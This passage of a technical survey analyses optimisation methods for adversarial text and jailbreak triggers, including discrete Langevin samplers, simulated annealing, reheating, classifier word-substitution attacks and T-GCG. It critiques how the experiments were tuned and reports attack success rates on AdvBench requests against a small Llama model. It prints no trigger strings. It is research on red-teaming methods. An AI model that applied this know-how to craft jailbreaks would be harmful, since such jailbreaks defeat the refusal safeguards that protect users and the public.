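Gibbs with Gradients changes one token per step, whereas Langevin dynamics moves every coordinate at once. Zhang and colleagues carried this over to discrete variables. A Langevin step draws $x'$ from a Gaussian with mean $x - h\nabla L(x)$ and variance $2hT$ in each coordinate. Writing $a$ for this variance, the density is proportional to

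$$\exp\left(-\frac{|x' - x + h\nabla L(x)|^2}{2a}\right)$$

Nothing in this formula requires $x'$ to be continuous. Zhang and colleagues evaluate it only at valid states and divide by the total over those states. Expanding the square gives a term in $|\nabla L|^2$, which is the same for every $x'$ and therefore cancels. Since $h/a = 1/(2T)$, the rest is

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\nabla L(x)\cdot(x' - x)}{2T} - \frac{|x' - x|^2}{2a}\right)$$

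This is the discrete Langevin proposal with step size $a$. The first term is the informed weight $e^{-\Delta/(2T)}$, but it uses the estimated change instead of the true one. The second term penalises distance.

Both terms are sums over positions, so the search can draw the token at each position independently. For 15 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it computes only 480,000 weights from one gradient, although the proposal can produce any of the $3.8 \times 10^{67}$ possible triggers.

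Suppose one position has three possible tokens and $a = 1$. The loss change estimated from the gradient is 0 for keeping the current token, $-1$ for swapping to the second and $+0.5$ for swapping to the third. The squared distance between any two different one-hot vectors is 2, so each swap subtracts $2/(2a) = 1$ from the exponent.

| Token | Predicted change | Exponent at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 1$ | Exponent at $T = 0.1$ | Probability at $T = 0.1$ |
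|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Second | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | 0.32 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Third | $+0.5$ | $-1.25$ | 0.15 | $-3.5$ | 0.0005 |

With a real vocabulary, $a = 1$ would be far too large, because the current token has 31,999 alternatives. If the gradient favours none of them, about one token in a 15-token trigger would change every 1,000 steps at $a = 0.05$, about one per step at $a = 0.077$, about nine per step at $a = 0.1$, and nearly all 15 per step at $a = 0.2$. The useful range of $a$ is narrow, as it is for noise on embeddings.

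When Zhang and colleagues removed the distance penalty from the proposal on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple generative network with binary units, the acceptance rate fell from 51% to 0.005%. Without the penalty, the search changed far too many units at once for its linear estimates to be accurate.

Changing several tokens at once can take a search past a barrier, as in the jump from AA to CC in the grid of nine invented losses. If the gradient predicted the effect of every single-token swap exactly, the chance of proposing this jump with $a = 1$ would be about 1 in 170 at $T = 0.5$ but only about 1 in 5 million at $T = 0.1$, because each of the two swaps would raise the loss on its own.

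*Discrete Langevin Samplers via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2023) treats Gibbs with Gradients and the discrete Langevin proposal as approximations to the same random process, in which the search jumps from one trigger to another at rates set by the informed weights. Gibbs with Gradients simulates one jump at a time, while the discrete Langevin proposal lets all positions jump in parallel. Sun and colleagues object that the discrete Langevin proposal always gives the current token a weight of 1. In the random process, the chance of staying should fall as the rate of leaving rises. In the three-token example at $T = 1$, their formula gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.39 and 0.12, so it moves to the better token somewhat more often.

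### What happens as the temperature falls

If $T$ approaches zero while $a$ stays fixed, the predicted change outweighs the distance penalty, so each position greedily takes the token with the most negative predicted change. GCG ranks tokens in the same way, but it changes one position and computes the resulting loss. The discrete Langevin proposal changes every position at once and, without an acceptance step, doesn't check whether the loss fell.

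A greedy search that changes several positions at once can alternate forever between bad triggers. In a small example, a trigger has two positions, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and the loss is $(x + y - 1)^2$. The triggers $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a loss of 0, and the other two have a loss of 1. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is negative in both positions, so the search changes both to 1. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is positive in both, so the search changes both back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

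Random choice breaks the cycle because sometimes only one position changes. At $T = 1$ and $a = 1$, the search spends half its time at good triggers. Cooling to $T = 0.1$, with $a$ still 1, makes the search much worse. It leaves the cycle only about once in 6,700 steps. Once it reaches a good trigger, the gradient is zero and does not favor staying, so the search leaves after about two steps. It spends about 0.03% of its time at good triggers, although the Gibbs distribution assigns them a probability of more than 99.99%.

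Lowering the step size $a$ along with the temperature $T$ fixes this. At $T = 0.1$ and $a = 0.04$, the search spends more than 99.99% of its time at good triggers. Since $a = 2hT$, keeping the learning rate $h$ constant lowers $a$ as the temperature falls, and $h = 0.2$ gives $a = 0.04$ here.

With a constant learning rate $h$, the zero-temperature limit changes tokens less readily. On one-hot vectors, a token changes only if the predicted drop in loss exceeds $1/h$. On embeddings, the search moves to the token nearest the end of the gradient step, as MuCoLa does without noise. In both cases, the search stops changing tokens when no replacement has a large enough predicted drop in loss. A cooling schedule for this proposal therefore has to specify both $T$ and $a$, because lowering $T$ alone can lead the search to the wrong triggers.

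### The acceptance step and its cost

The Metropolis rule assumes that the search proposes each swap as often as its reverse. Hastings' extension corrects for unequal proposals by accepting $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-(L(x') - L(x))/T}\; \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

The first factor uses measured losses, so a wrong prediction can no longer bias the limit. In the example with two positions, a search at $T = 0.1$ and $a = 1$ would still take thousands of steps to find a good trigger, but would then stay there.

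Zhang and colleagues count two gradients and two losses for each corrected step, and one gradient for each step without the correction. But a program can store the loss and gradient for the current trigger, so each new proposal needs only one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, one GCG step with 512 candidates takes as much as about 170 corrected Langevin steps. This comparison favors the sampler, because GCG can evaluate its candidates in parallel while Langevin steps must run one after another.

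The correction can also leave the search stuck. Suppose that in the three-token example at $T = 0.1$, the gradient favours the second token, but swapping it in actually raises the loss by 1. If the gradient after the swap favours the original token just as strongly, the search accepts the swap about once in 22,000 attempts. Each rejection leaves the trigger and its gradient unchanged, so 98% of the next proposals are the same bad swap. GCG would compute the loss for that swap once and take a better candidate from the batch.

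The corrected sampler does well on easier problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an Ising model, a grid of 25 binary variables in which neighbours influence each other. It changed about six variables per step and had an acceptance rate of 52%. A version of Gibbs with Gradients that changes up to six variables had a rate of 43% and took six times as much computation. The log-probability of an Ising model is quadratic, which is the most favourable case for the corrected sampler.

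### What the guarantees assume

With the acceptance step, the search converges to the Gibbs distribution at any fixed temperature. This holds for any shape of the loss, but it gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

For the uncorrected sampler, Zhang and colleagues first assume that the log-probability is quadratic, $x^{\mathsf{T}}Wx + b^{\mathsf{T}}x$ plus a constant. For one-hot vectors, this means that the loss is a sum of one contribution from each token and one from each pair of tokens. The sum of absolute differences between the sampler's limiting probabilities and the correct ones is then at most

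$$Z\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2a} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $W$ and $Z$ is the total by which the Gibbs formula divides. The error vanishes as $a$ goes to zero. The loss $(x + y - 1)^2$ is quadratic with $\lambda = -2/T$, so the exponent is negative only if $a$ is below $T/2$. This fits the example, where the search failed at $a = 1$ and worked at $a = 0.04$.

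For a real trigger, the bound is too loose to use. If the loss is roughly flat over most of the $3.8 \times 10^{67}$ triggers, $Z$ is about that large. Even allowing for the greater distance between one-hot vectors, the bound is informative only when $a$ is below about 0.006. At that step size, the sampler would almost never change a token unless the predicted gain were enormous.

Zhang and colleagues' second theorem covers losses that are not quadratic. Its bound has an additional term of the form $c_1(e^{c_2\varepsilon} - 1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the gradient of the log-probability and the gradient of a quadratic function. This term doesn't vanish as $a$ shrinks. Since the log-probability is $-L/T$ plus a constant, cooling from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.1$ multiplies $\varepsilon$ by ten. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the low temperatures where an annealed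 search is supposed to settle on a good trigger.

A language model's loss meets the basic requirements. The vocabulary is finite, and the loss has a gradient because the model also accepts mixtures of tokens. But the loss is not quadratic. If a useful word consists of three tokens, much of its effect appears only when all three are in place, and a quadratic function cannot fully capture that because it only adds up contributions from single tokens and pairs.

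Even when a gradient exists, it may not be useful. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two states, $-1$ and $1$, and log-probability $2\varepsilon\sin(\pi x/2)$. The gradient is zero at both states, as in the two-well example for MuCoLa, so the uncorrected sampler spends half its time at each, however much more probable one is than the other.

In *Gradient-based Discrete Sampling with Automatic Cyclical Scheduling*, Pynadath, Hariharan and colleagues (2024) prove that after $n$ steps of the corrected sampler, the error in the probability of any set of states is at most $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. They assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the log-probability is strongly concave, which means that the relaxed loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. A bowl-shaped loss can still have local optima when restricted to tokens, but nothing suggests that a language model's loss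 is bowl-shaped between its tokens.

The rate also gets worse quickly as the number of tokens grows. The constant $\epsilon$ contains the factor $e^{-D^2/(2a)}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two states. For 15 one-hot tokens, $D^2 = 30$, so at $a = 0.1$ this factor is about $10^{-65}$. The bound therefore allows about as many steps as trying every trigger would take.

None of these theorems covers a falling temperature. Hajek's theorem does not apply either, because it assumes that the proposals stay the same during cooling, and the proposals here depend on $T$.

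### Cycling the step size

Pynadath and colleagues wanted a sampler that finds several separate regions of high probability. In a two-dimensional test, a random walk found all the regions but captured them poorly. Two gradient-based samplers captured one region in detail but did not reach the others, because the gradient pointed back to it whenever they moved away.

The sampler starts each cycle with a large step size, lowers it along a cosine curve to a minimum, and then resets it. The temperature stays constant, and every step includes the acceptance test. Each cycle therefore moves from distant to nearby proposals without making the test more lenient toward higher losses.

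Large steps tend to have low acceptance rates, so the method also varies how strongly the proposal follows the gradient, by replacing the factor $1/2$ in front of the predicted change with a number $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1. Small steps need a $\beta$ near 0.5, for the reason given above. With very large steps, the distance penalty vanishes and the search could sample triggers directly from their Gibbs distribution, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. For each step size, the method uses the $\beta$ with the highest average acceptance rate.

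Tuning takes 500 steps in runs of at least 5,000. It searches for the largest and smallest step sizes that give a target acceptance rate, normally 50%. The search starts from a very large step size and works downwards, because several step sizes can give the same acceptance rate and it might otherwise miss the largest.

Pynadath and colleagues tested the sampler mainly on generative models of images. Training such a model requires sampling from it, so better samples should lead to a better model. The table gives the log-likelihood of new images, where higher is better, after training with each sampler. Zhang and colleagues earlier reported results for the same four datasets.

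| Dataset | Gibbs with Gradients | Discrete Langevin, reported by Zhang and colleagues | Discrete Langevin, reported by Pynadath and colleagues | Cyclical sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static MNIST | $-80.01$ | $-79.46$ | $-80.03$ | $-79.91$ |
| Dynamic MNIST | $-80.51$ | $-79.54$ | $-80.12$ | $-79.63$ |
| Omniglot | $-94.72$ | $-91.11$ | $-99.24$ | $-91.49$ |
| Caltech | $-96.20$ | $-87.82$ | $-98.00$ | $-89.26$ |

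Pynadath and colleagues gave the cyclical sampler and the discrete Langevin sampler the same computing budget, and the cyclical sampler did better on every dataset. But Zhang and colleagues reported better results for the discrete Langevin sampler than Pynadath and colleagues got with the cyclical one. The two papers may have used different budgets or settings, so cycling could help mainly when sampling is short or poorly tuned.

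The convergence theorem doesn't support cycling either. Its rate for a whole cycle depends only on the last and smallest step size, where $\epsilon$ is smallest, so a sampler with a larger constant step size has a better bound.

### Reheating a search that wanders

*Reheated Gradient-based Discrete Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization* (Li and Zhang, 2025) applies gradient-based samplers with a cooling schedule to problems on networks, such as finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them. In one run of 10,000 steps, the search stopped improving after about 4,000. It kept finding new solutions, further and further from the one where progress had stopped, but all had almost the same value. Li and Zhang call this "wandering in contours" and distinguish it from getting trapped, where the solutions cluster together.

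They blame misleading gradients together with low temperatures. In their one-dimensional example, the search has to minimise

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{4}{3}x^3 + \tfrac{15}{8}x^2$$

over the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The relaxed function has a local minimum at 2.5, so the gradient at 2 points to 3 and the gradient at 3 points to 2. The search goes back and forth between them.

The values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.79, 0.83 and 1.13, so a Metropolis search over whole numbers could walk downhill from 3 to 0 without gradients or any barrier to cross. At 2, the discrete Langevin proposal with $a = 1$ gives the uphill step to 3 about 1.6 times the weight of the downhill step to 1 at $T = 1$, and about 150 times at $T = 0.1$. In this example, a higher temperature helps by weakening the influence of a misleading gradient.

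Their other example does have a barrier. The loss over two binary variables is 0 at $(0, 0)$, 0.5 if exactly one variable is 1, and $-1$ at $(1, 1)$. Li and Zhang ran three gradient-based samplers from $(0, 0)$ for 20 steps, 100,000 times at each of several constant temperatures. For all three, the share of runs that reached $(1, 1)$ fell sharply at lower temperatures. The gradient makes escape harder because at $(0, 0)$ it predicts that changing either variable will raise the loss by 1.5, three times the true rise.

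Reheating raises the temperature when the search stops making progress. If the loss changes by less than 0.01 at each of 100 consecutive steps, the schedule goes back to an earlier, higher temperature and cools again from there. Li and Zhang take this temperature from a quantity in physics called the specific heat:

$$C = \frac{\text{variance of the last 100 losses}}{T^2}$$

For a search that has settled into the Gibbs distribution, the specific heat $C$ is the rate at which the average loss rises with temperature. A peak in $C$ marks the critical temperature, around which the search changes from exploring widely to concentrating on good solutions. In the earlier example, where the best trigger has a loss of 0 and its 479,985 neighbours each have a loss of 3, $C$ is about 2 at $T = 0.32$, 43 at $T = 0.23$ and 0.4 at $T = 0.15$. The peak lies where the best trigger has the same weight as all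 its neighbours combined. A real run also shows a false peak at the start, when the loss is falling rapidly, so the method ignores the first part of the run.

For the largest independent set in random networks of 700 to 800 nodes, the results were as follows.

| Sampler | Average size without reheating | Average size with reheating |
|---|---|---|
| Path auxiliary sampler, one run | 43.37 | 44.18 |
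| Discrete Langevin, one run | 42.92 | 43.58 |
| Discrete Langevin Monte Carlo, one run | 42.94 | 43.64 |
| Path auxiliary sampler, 32 runs | 45.16 | 45.24 |

Reheating helped all three samplers in single runs, but it increased the running time of the path auxiliary sampler from 8 to 17 minutes. When Li and Zhang compared the two versions at equal running time, the one without reheating did better for the first 200 seconds and worse for the remaining 800.

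Running the same sampler 32 times without reheating gave a better result than a single reheated run, but took 225 minutes. Adding reheating to the 32 runs hardly improved them. Reheating therefore seems to provide some of the benefit of multiple runs in much less time. The gains were smaller on other problems, such as an increase from 422.65 to 422.76 on a set of networks derived from logic puzzles.

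The reheating rule would need adjusting for adversarial text. In Li and Zhang's problems, the objective mostly counts nodes, so a difference below 0.01 means practically no change. The token-forcing loss varies continuously and could easily change by more than 0.01 at every step while the search swaps tokens without making progress. Li and Zhang found no clear pattern in how the number of steps before reheating affects the results, and they give no theoretical analysis of the method.

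### Applications to text

Zhang and colleagues tested the discrete Langevin proposal on real text by hiding a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and sampling replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps. Each sampler ran for 50 steps and produced 25 versions of every sentence, from which they kept the five most likely. Self-BLEU measures how similar the versions are to each other, and corpus BLEU is a rough measure of quality. With the smaller BERT model, the results were:

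| Sampler | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Corpus BLEU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling, no gradient | 86.8 | 23.8 |
| Gibbs with Gradients | 82.0 | 22.8 |
| Discrete Langevin, uncorrected | 72.4 | 21.8 |
| Discrete Langevin, corrected | 72.6 | 21.9 |

The Langevin samplers produced much more varied text, though its quality was slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variety to changing several words together, since one new word often does not fit unless others change too. The acceptance step made almost no difference here.

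Pynadath and colleagues hid half the words and used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to fill them in. On sentences from fairy tales, the cyclical sampler produced more varied text than the discrete Langevin sampler, with a self-BLEU of 36.7 instead of 41.8. Its perplexity was higher, 369 instead of 281, which suggests worse text, but a grammar classifier rated more of it acceptable, 53.4% instead of 50.5%. Variety is less useful in a search for adversarial text, unless the search evaluates all the variants and keeps the best.

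Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, use a Langevin-style step to steer what a model writes. Their method keeps a second sequence of tokens, the bias sequence, which guides the text without having to be fluent itself:

1. Let the model write a response, and copy it into the bias sequence.
2. Compute the gradient of a score, such as a classifier's rating of positive sentiment, with respect to the tokens.
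3. At every position, draw a new bias token with a probability that grows exponentially with its gradient entry divided by a temperature.
4. Let the model write the response again, while penalising tokens whose embeddings are far from the bias token at that position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the response with the best score.

The method therefore takes every gradient at real text, and the model's generation process keeps the result fluent. Pynadath and Zhang compared the method with COLD, MuCoLa and BOLT. BOLT also steers the model during generation, but it uses continuous bias vectors, which it updates with Adam and Gaussian noise.

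| Method | Positive sentiment, independent classifier | Perplexity on the sentiment task | Average maximum toxicity | Texts containing the keyword | Perplexity on the keyword task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.515 | 15.9 | 0.266 | 100% | 242 |
| MuCoLa | 0.843 | 34.8 | 0.269 | 100% | 475 |
| BOLT | 0.747 | 9.9 | 0.264 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| Discrete biasing | 0.894 | 11.8 | 0.211 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

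Discrete biasing controlled sentiment and toxicity best, though BOLT produced slightly more fluent text on the sentiment task. Over 50 steps, BOLT changed fewer and fewer tokens, while discrete biasing continued to change many and tried more different tokens at each position. Discrete biasing also generated 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, because it does not have to backpropagate through the generation process.

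BOLT is the closest comparison to discrete biasing, but the two methods also differ in how the bias enters the model. Pynadath and Zhang tested one of these differences, the scaling of the bias, and BOLT still did worse with the new scaling. Discrete biasing has much lower perplexity than COLD or MuCoLa on the keyword task, probably more because it lets the model write the text than because it samples tokens directly, since BOLT has most of the same advantage.

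Pynadath and Zhang mention that their method might also work for jailbreaks, but they report no test of this. The other samplers in this section have been tried on physical models, images, networks and ordinary text, and none of these papers includes a controlled test on adversarial triggers. The closest experiment is BERT infilling, which uses gradients through a language model with a full vocabulary. But it samples fluent text at a fixed temperature, whereas a trigger search needs a rare sequence with a very low loss. Finding one requires low temperatures, where these proposals depend most on an accurate gradient.

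## Random acceptance in greedy token search

Random acceptance requires only exact losses, which a greedy token search already computes. The search can therefore accept some worse triggers without using a relaxation or relying on the gradient at low temperatures. Attacks on text classifiers used random acceptance several years before anyone added it to GCG.

### Word substitution against classifiers

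A word-substitution attack starts from a real text, such as a film review, and replaces a few words until a classifier gives the wrong label. Most early attacks ranked the words by their influence on the classifier and replaced them in that order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *BESA*, pointed out that a fixed order can fail. Replacing the three highest-ranked words may leave the label unchanged even when replacing only the first and third would change it.

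BESA first finds one substitute for every word. BERT proposes words that fit the context, two filters remove those that change the meaning or the part of speech, and BESA keeps the word that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Simulated annealing then decides which substitutions to make. It minimises

$$y = P(\text{correct label}) + 0.01 \times (\text{number of words changed})$$

and uses the Metropolis rule when a substitution would raise $y$. Yang and colleagues compared BESA with four attacks that use a fixed order and with particle swarm optimisation, which searches over combinations of words. These are their results for a BERT classifier on short film reviews:

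| Attack | Order of substitutions | Attack success rate | Words replaced | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Fixed | 63.2% | 15.3% | 3,381 |
| TextFooler | Fixed | 73.9% | 20.9% | 1,845 |
| PWWS | Fixed | 81.0% | 14.7% | 2,598 |
| BAE | Fixed | 83.2% | 14.4% | 1,945 |
| Particle swarm | Searched | 92.4% | 11.9% | 53,699 |
| BESA | Annealed | 97.9% | 11.0% | 6,373 |

BAE and BERT-Attack also get their substitutes from BERT, so Yang and colleagues credit the improvement to annealing. The published settings make this doubtful. The temperature starts at 1,000 and the search ends when it falls below 50, but a substitution can raise $y$ by only about 1. Under the published cooling rule, the search makes 20 proposals at each of three temperatures (1,000, 500 and 167). Even at 167, it would accept a rise of 1 with 99.4% probability.

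BESA therefore accepts practically every proposal, and its pseudocode has no move that restores an original word. In effect, it makes substitutions from the top of the ranking in a partly random order until the classifier errs. Varying the order may well help, but the cooling can hardly have contributed. A fair test would have compared BESA with random ordering given the same number of attempts.

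*Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses temperatures that suit the objective. Its method, ATGSL-SA, starts at a temperature of 0.1 and never goes below 0.01. It accepts a substitution that raises the objective by 0.1 about 37% of the time at the start, but only about once in 22,000 attempts at the lowest temperature. The objective includes a penalty for changing the text's meaning, and the temperature rises when a proposed text is closer in meaning to the original than the current text is.

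ATGSL-SA had a higher success rate than BESA in all 20 combinations of dataset and classifier, by between 0.3 and 7.5 percentage points. For BERT on short film reviews, the rates were 94.1% for ATGSL-SA and 93.2% for BESA. Yang and colleagues had reported 97.9% for BESA on the same kind of task, so the two papers' results for BESA differ by more than the two methods do in this case.

The two methods also use different substitutes. ATGSL-SA takes its words from WordNet, which groups synonyms, and HowNet, which describes words by smaller units of meaning. Without HowNet, its success rate on the film reviews fell from 94.1% to 89.6%, below BESA's. The supply of substitutes therefore mattered more here than any difference in annealing. Li and colleagues also trained a BERT model on ATGSL-SA's successful texts. An attack using this model's substitutes reached 97.4% in less than half the time,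 not counting the training.

These results are little evidence about searching for triggers. A word-substitution attack starts from a meaningful text and chooses among a few substitutes for each word. A trigger search can put any token in any position, and it usually starts from a useless text.

### Two temperatures in T-GCG

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, added random choice to GCG in two places. Each step of their method, T-GCG, goes as follows:

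1. Compute the one-hot gradient at each position, as in GCG.
2. At each position, draw 256 tokens from the whole vocabulary. Token $j$, with gradient entry $g_j$, has a probability proportional to $e^{-g_j/T_1}$.
3. Build 100 single-swap candidates as GCG does, but take the new tokens from these draws instead of a shortlist.
4. Measure the loss of every candidate. Choose the next trigger with a probability proportional to $e^{-\Delta/T_2}$, where $\Delta$ is the candidate's loss minus the lowest loss in the batch.

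At step $n$ with current loss $L$, the temperatures are

$$T_1 = 0.01 \times 0.96^{\,n}, \qquad T_2 = \alpha L$$

and Tan and colleagues tried $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

The token temperature $T_1$ follows a geometric schedule, halving about every 17 steps. Over a 200-step run, it falls from 0.01 to about 0.000003.

The selection temperature $T_2$ depends on the loss rather than the number of steps. If a search with $\alpha = 0.005$ stalls at a loss of 2, $T_2$ stays at 0.01. It falls only when the search makes progress, and it rises again if the search moves to a worse trigger. This has some appeal, since noise is needed only when the search is stuck. But Hajek's theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the theorem assumes a schedule that is fixed in advance and tends to zero.

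Because $T_2$ is proportional to the loss, only relative differences in loss matter. A candidate whose loss exceeds the lowest in the batch by 1% of the current loss gets 14% of the best candidate's weight at $\alpha = 0.005$ and 37% at $\alpha = 0.01$. If the excess is 5%, it gets about 1/22,000 of the best candidate's weight at $\alpha = 0.005$ and 1/150 at $\alpha = 0.01$. T-GCG therefore chooses almost entirely among candidates that are nearly as good as the best.

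### Choosing from a batch is not a Metropolis test

The Metropolis rule compares a proposal with the current trigger. T-GCG, like GCG, compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps the current trigger only if it happens to draw a token that is already in place. As $T_2$ approaches zero, T-GCG therefore comes to select the candidate with the lowest loss in the batch, as GCG does, whereas a Metropolis search comes to reject any proposal that increases the loss.

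The grid of nine invented losses shows how T-GCG differs from a Metropolis search. At the local optimum AA, the loss is 2.0 and the four neighbours have losses of 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5. Suppose the batch contains all four and $\alpha = 0.005$, so $T_2 = 0.01$. The candidate with a loss of 3.0 gets only $e^{-20}$ times the weight of BA, which has a loss of 2.8, so T-GCG almost certainly moves to BA. It then almost certainly returns to AA and keeps alternating between the two, as GCG would. A Metropolis search at the same temperature would accept the move to BA with a probability of $e^{-80}$, so in practice it would never leave AA.

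T-GCG leaves AA because it excludes the current trigger from the comparison. The temperature does not affect this move and would help only by breaking the cycle at BA. At $\alpha = 0.07$, fourteen times the smaller setting, the search would move from BA to BB or BC about one time in seven, and from either it would probably reach the best trigger, CC.

Choosing from a batch also changes where the search spends its time in the long run. Suppose that the temperature $T$ is fixed and every batch contains all the neighbours of the current trigger. The probability of moving from $x$ to a neighbour $y$ is then

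$$\frac{e^{-L(y)/T}}{N(x)}, \qquad N(x) = \sum_{y' \text{ next to } x} e^{-L(y')/T}$$

If the search spends time at each trigger in proportion to $e^{-L(x)/T}\,N(x)$, the flow from $x$ to $y$ is proportional to $e^{-(L(x)+L(y))/T}$. The flow from $y$ to $x$ is the same, so this distribution doesn't change from step to step. It differs from the Gibbs distribution by the factor $N(x)$, which gives more weight to triggers with low-loss neighbours.

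At a low enough temperature, such a search settles on the pair of adjacent triggers with the lowest combined loss. For example, it would settle on two adjacent triggers with a loss of 1 each rather than a trigger with a loss of 0 whose neighbours all have a loss of 3. The random batches and changing temperature of T-GCG complicate the calculation, but they do not restore the Gibbs distribution. Saving the best trigger visited would reduce this problem, but the published pseudocode for T-GCG returns the last one.

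Some later searches do compare candidates with the current trigger. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which concerns attacks on speech-driven models, describes an annealing test that does this. *Speedbumps* (2026) scores the current trigger alongside the candidates and replaces it only if the best candidate is strictly better, so it never moves uphill. In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) agrees with Tan and colleagues that always taking the lowest loss is short-sighted, but favours candidates that are expected to remain useful later in the search instead of using random acceptance.

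### The noise that GCG already has

Ordinary GCG chooses its shortlist and its final trigger deterministically, but between these steps it draws a batch at random, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also describes. T-GCG keeps this random draw in step 3. Tan and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe token choice and trigger choice in ordinary GCG as "fully deterministic".

The amount of noise in ordinary GCG depends on the batch size. For a 20-token trigger, the original batch of 512 contains the best shortlisted swap about 10% of the time, but the batch of 100 that Tan and colleagues used contains it only about 2% of the time. Their plain GCG was therefore noisier than the original, and their experiment compares two amounts of noise.

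### Why the scale of the gradient matters

The draw in step 2 depends on the ratio of the gradient entries to $T_1$, so whether a temperature of 0.01 is high or low depends on the size of those entries. Tan and colleagues do not report the entries, so the following example assumes values for them.

Suppose 256 useful tokens each have a gradient of $-0.05$ and 128,000 others have a gradient of 0. At $T_1 = 0.01$, each useful token has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$ and each of the others has a weight of 1. The useful tokens then get

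$$\frac{256 \times 148}{256 \times 148 + 128{,}000} \approx 23\%$$

of the draws. GCG would put all 256 on its shortlist. Each useless token is 148 times less likely than a useful one, but there are 500 times as many of them.

The outcome changes greatly with the assumed gradient:

| Gradient of the useful tokens | Useful share of draws at the start | Steps until the useful share reaches half |
|---|---|---|
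| $-0.5$ | Over 99.99% | 0 |
| $-0.05$ | 23% | 6 |
| $-0.005$ | 0.3% | 62 |
| $-0.0005$ | 0.2% | 119 |

With the largest gradient, the search almost never draws useless tokens, even at the start, but with the smallest, the gradient doesn't guide the search for more than half of its 200 steps. The same schedule can therefore produce anything from almost no exploration to almost pure exploration, depending on the program.

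Even the choice between summing and averaging the loss over the target tokens, which varies between programs, can have this effect. For a 20-token target, averaging divides every gradient entry by 20, which would reduce the useful share in the first example from 23% to 0.3%. Averaging would not affect the choice of the next trigger, because $T_2$ shrinks along with the loss. Making $T_1$ proportional to the typical size of the gradient would protect the token draw in the same way.

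The search can still work when few tokens are useful, because step 4 measures exact losses. But with a batch of 100, it would draw on average 23 useful candidates per step in the first case and only one every three steps when the gradient is $-0.005$.

The pseudocode does not specify whether the 256 draws can repeat a token, which matters at the end of the schedule. Drawing without repeats approaches GCG's ordinary shortlist as $T_1$ falls. If repeats are allowed, the token with the most negative gradient eventually fills all 256 places. A 20-token trigger would then have at most 20 different candidates, and most of the batch of 100 would be duplicates. This would make the search much narrower than GCG at the stage meant to refine a good trigger.

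### What the T-GCG experiment found

Tan and colleagues tested T-GCG on LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. They ran each attack with ten random seeds. Each run had 200 steps with a batch of 100, or 20,000 exact evaluations, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG setup. They hoped the added exploration would make up for the fewer evaluations.

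The first measure of success, refusal matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no listed phrase such as "I'm sorry". For the second, GPT-4o, a larger model, separately judged whether the response was actually harmful. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Success by refusal matching | Success judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
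| T-GCG, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

At the smaller setting, T-GCG scored 4.9 points higher than plain GCG by refusal matching and 2.1 points lower according to GPT-4o. If the standard deviations describe the spread between the ten seeds, the gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the loss about one. The gain would be modest evidence on its own, and it is weaker because it is the best of four comparisons with plain GCG.

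More exploration lowered both scores. With $\alpha = 0.01$, T-GCG scored 8.1 points below plain GCG according to GPT-4o. This gap, about five standard errors, is the clearest difference in the table and is evidence against adding noise.

Tan and colleagues interpret the higher refusal-matching score as a sign that responses came closer to the target text. But refusal matching also counts evasive or meaningless responses as successes. Tan and colleagues do not report the final token-forcing loss, which would show directly whether T-GCG searched better.

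The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two temperatures, since each T-GCG row uses both. Noise in the token draw might have helped while noise in the selection did harm, or the reverse. Testing this would require runs with each temperature alone. A plain GCG run with a different batch size would show whether the existing noise was already too high.

Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect that better tuning could raise both scores. They did not report T-GCG results for the larger model in their study, GPT-OSS-20B, on which GPT-4o judged only 4.0% of plain GCG's attacks successful. They suggest that larger models are harder to attack because their losses have a more complicated shape. If so, a method for escaping local optima should be most useful on larger models. But the models also differ in their training, so the low success rate does not show that the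 search was getting stuck in local optima.

### Annealing combined with probe sampling

An earlier experiment had added simulated annealing to GCG, with no clear improvement in success. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced probe sampling mainly to reduce the computation in each step. A small draft model, GPT-2, scores all 512 candidates, while the target model scores a random sample of 32. The more closely the two models' rankings of the sample agree, the fewer of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates the target model then scores. At the average level of agreement, it scores about 35 of these, for a total of fewer than 70 candidates per step instead of 512.

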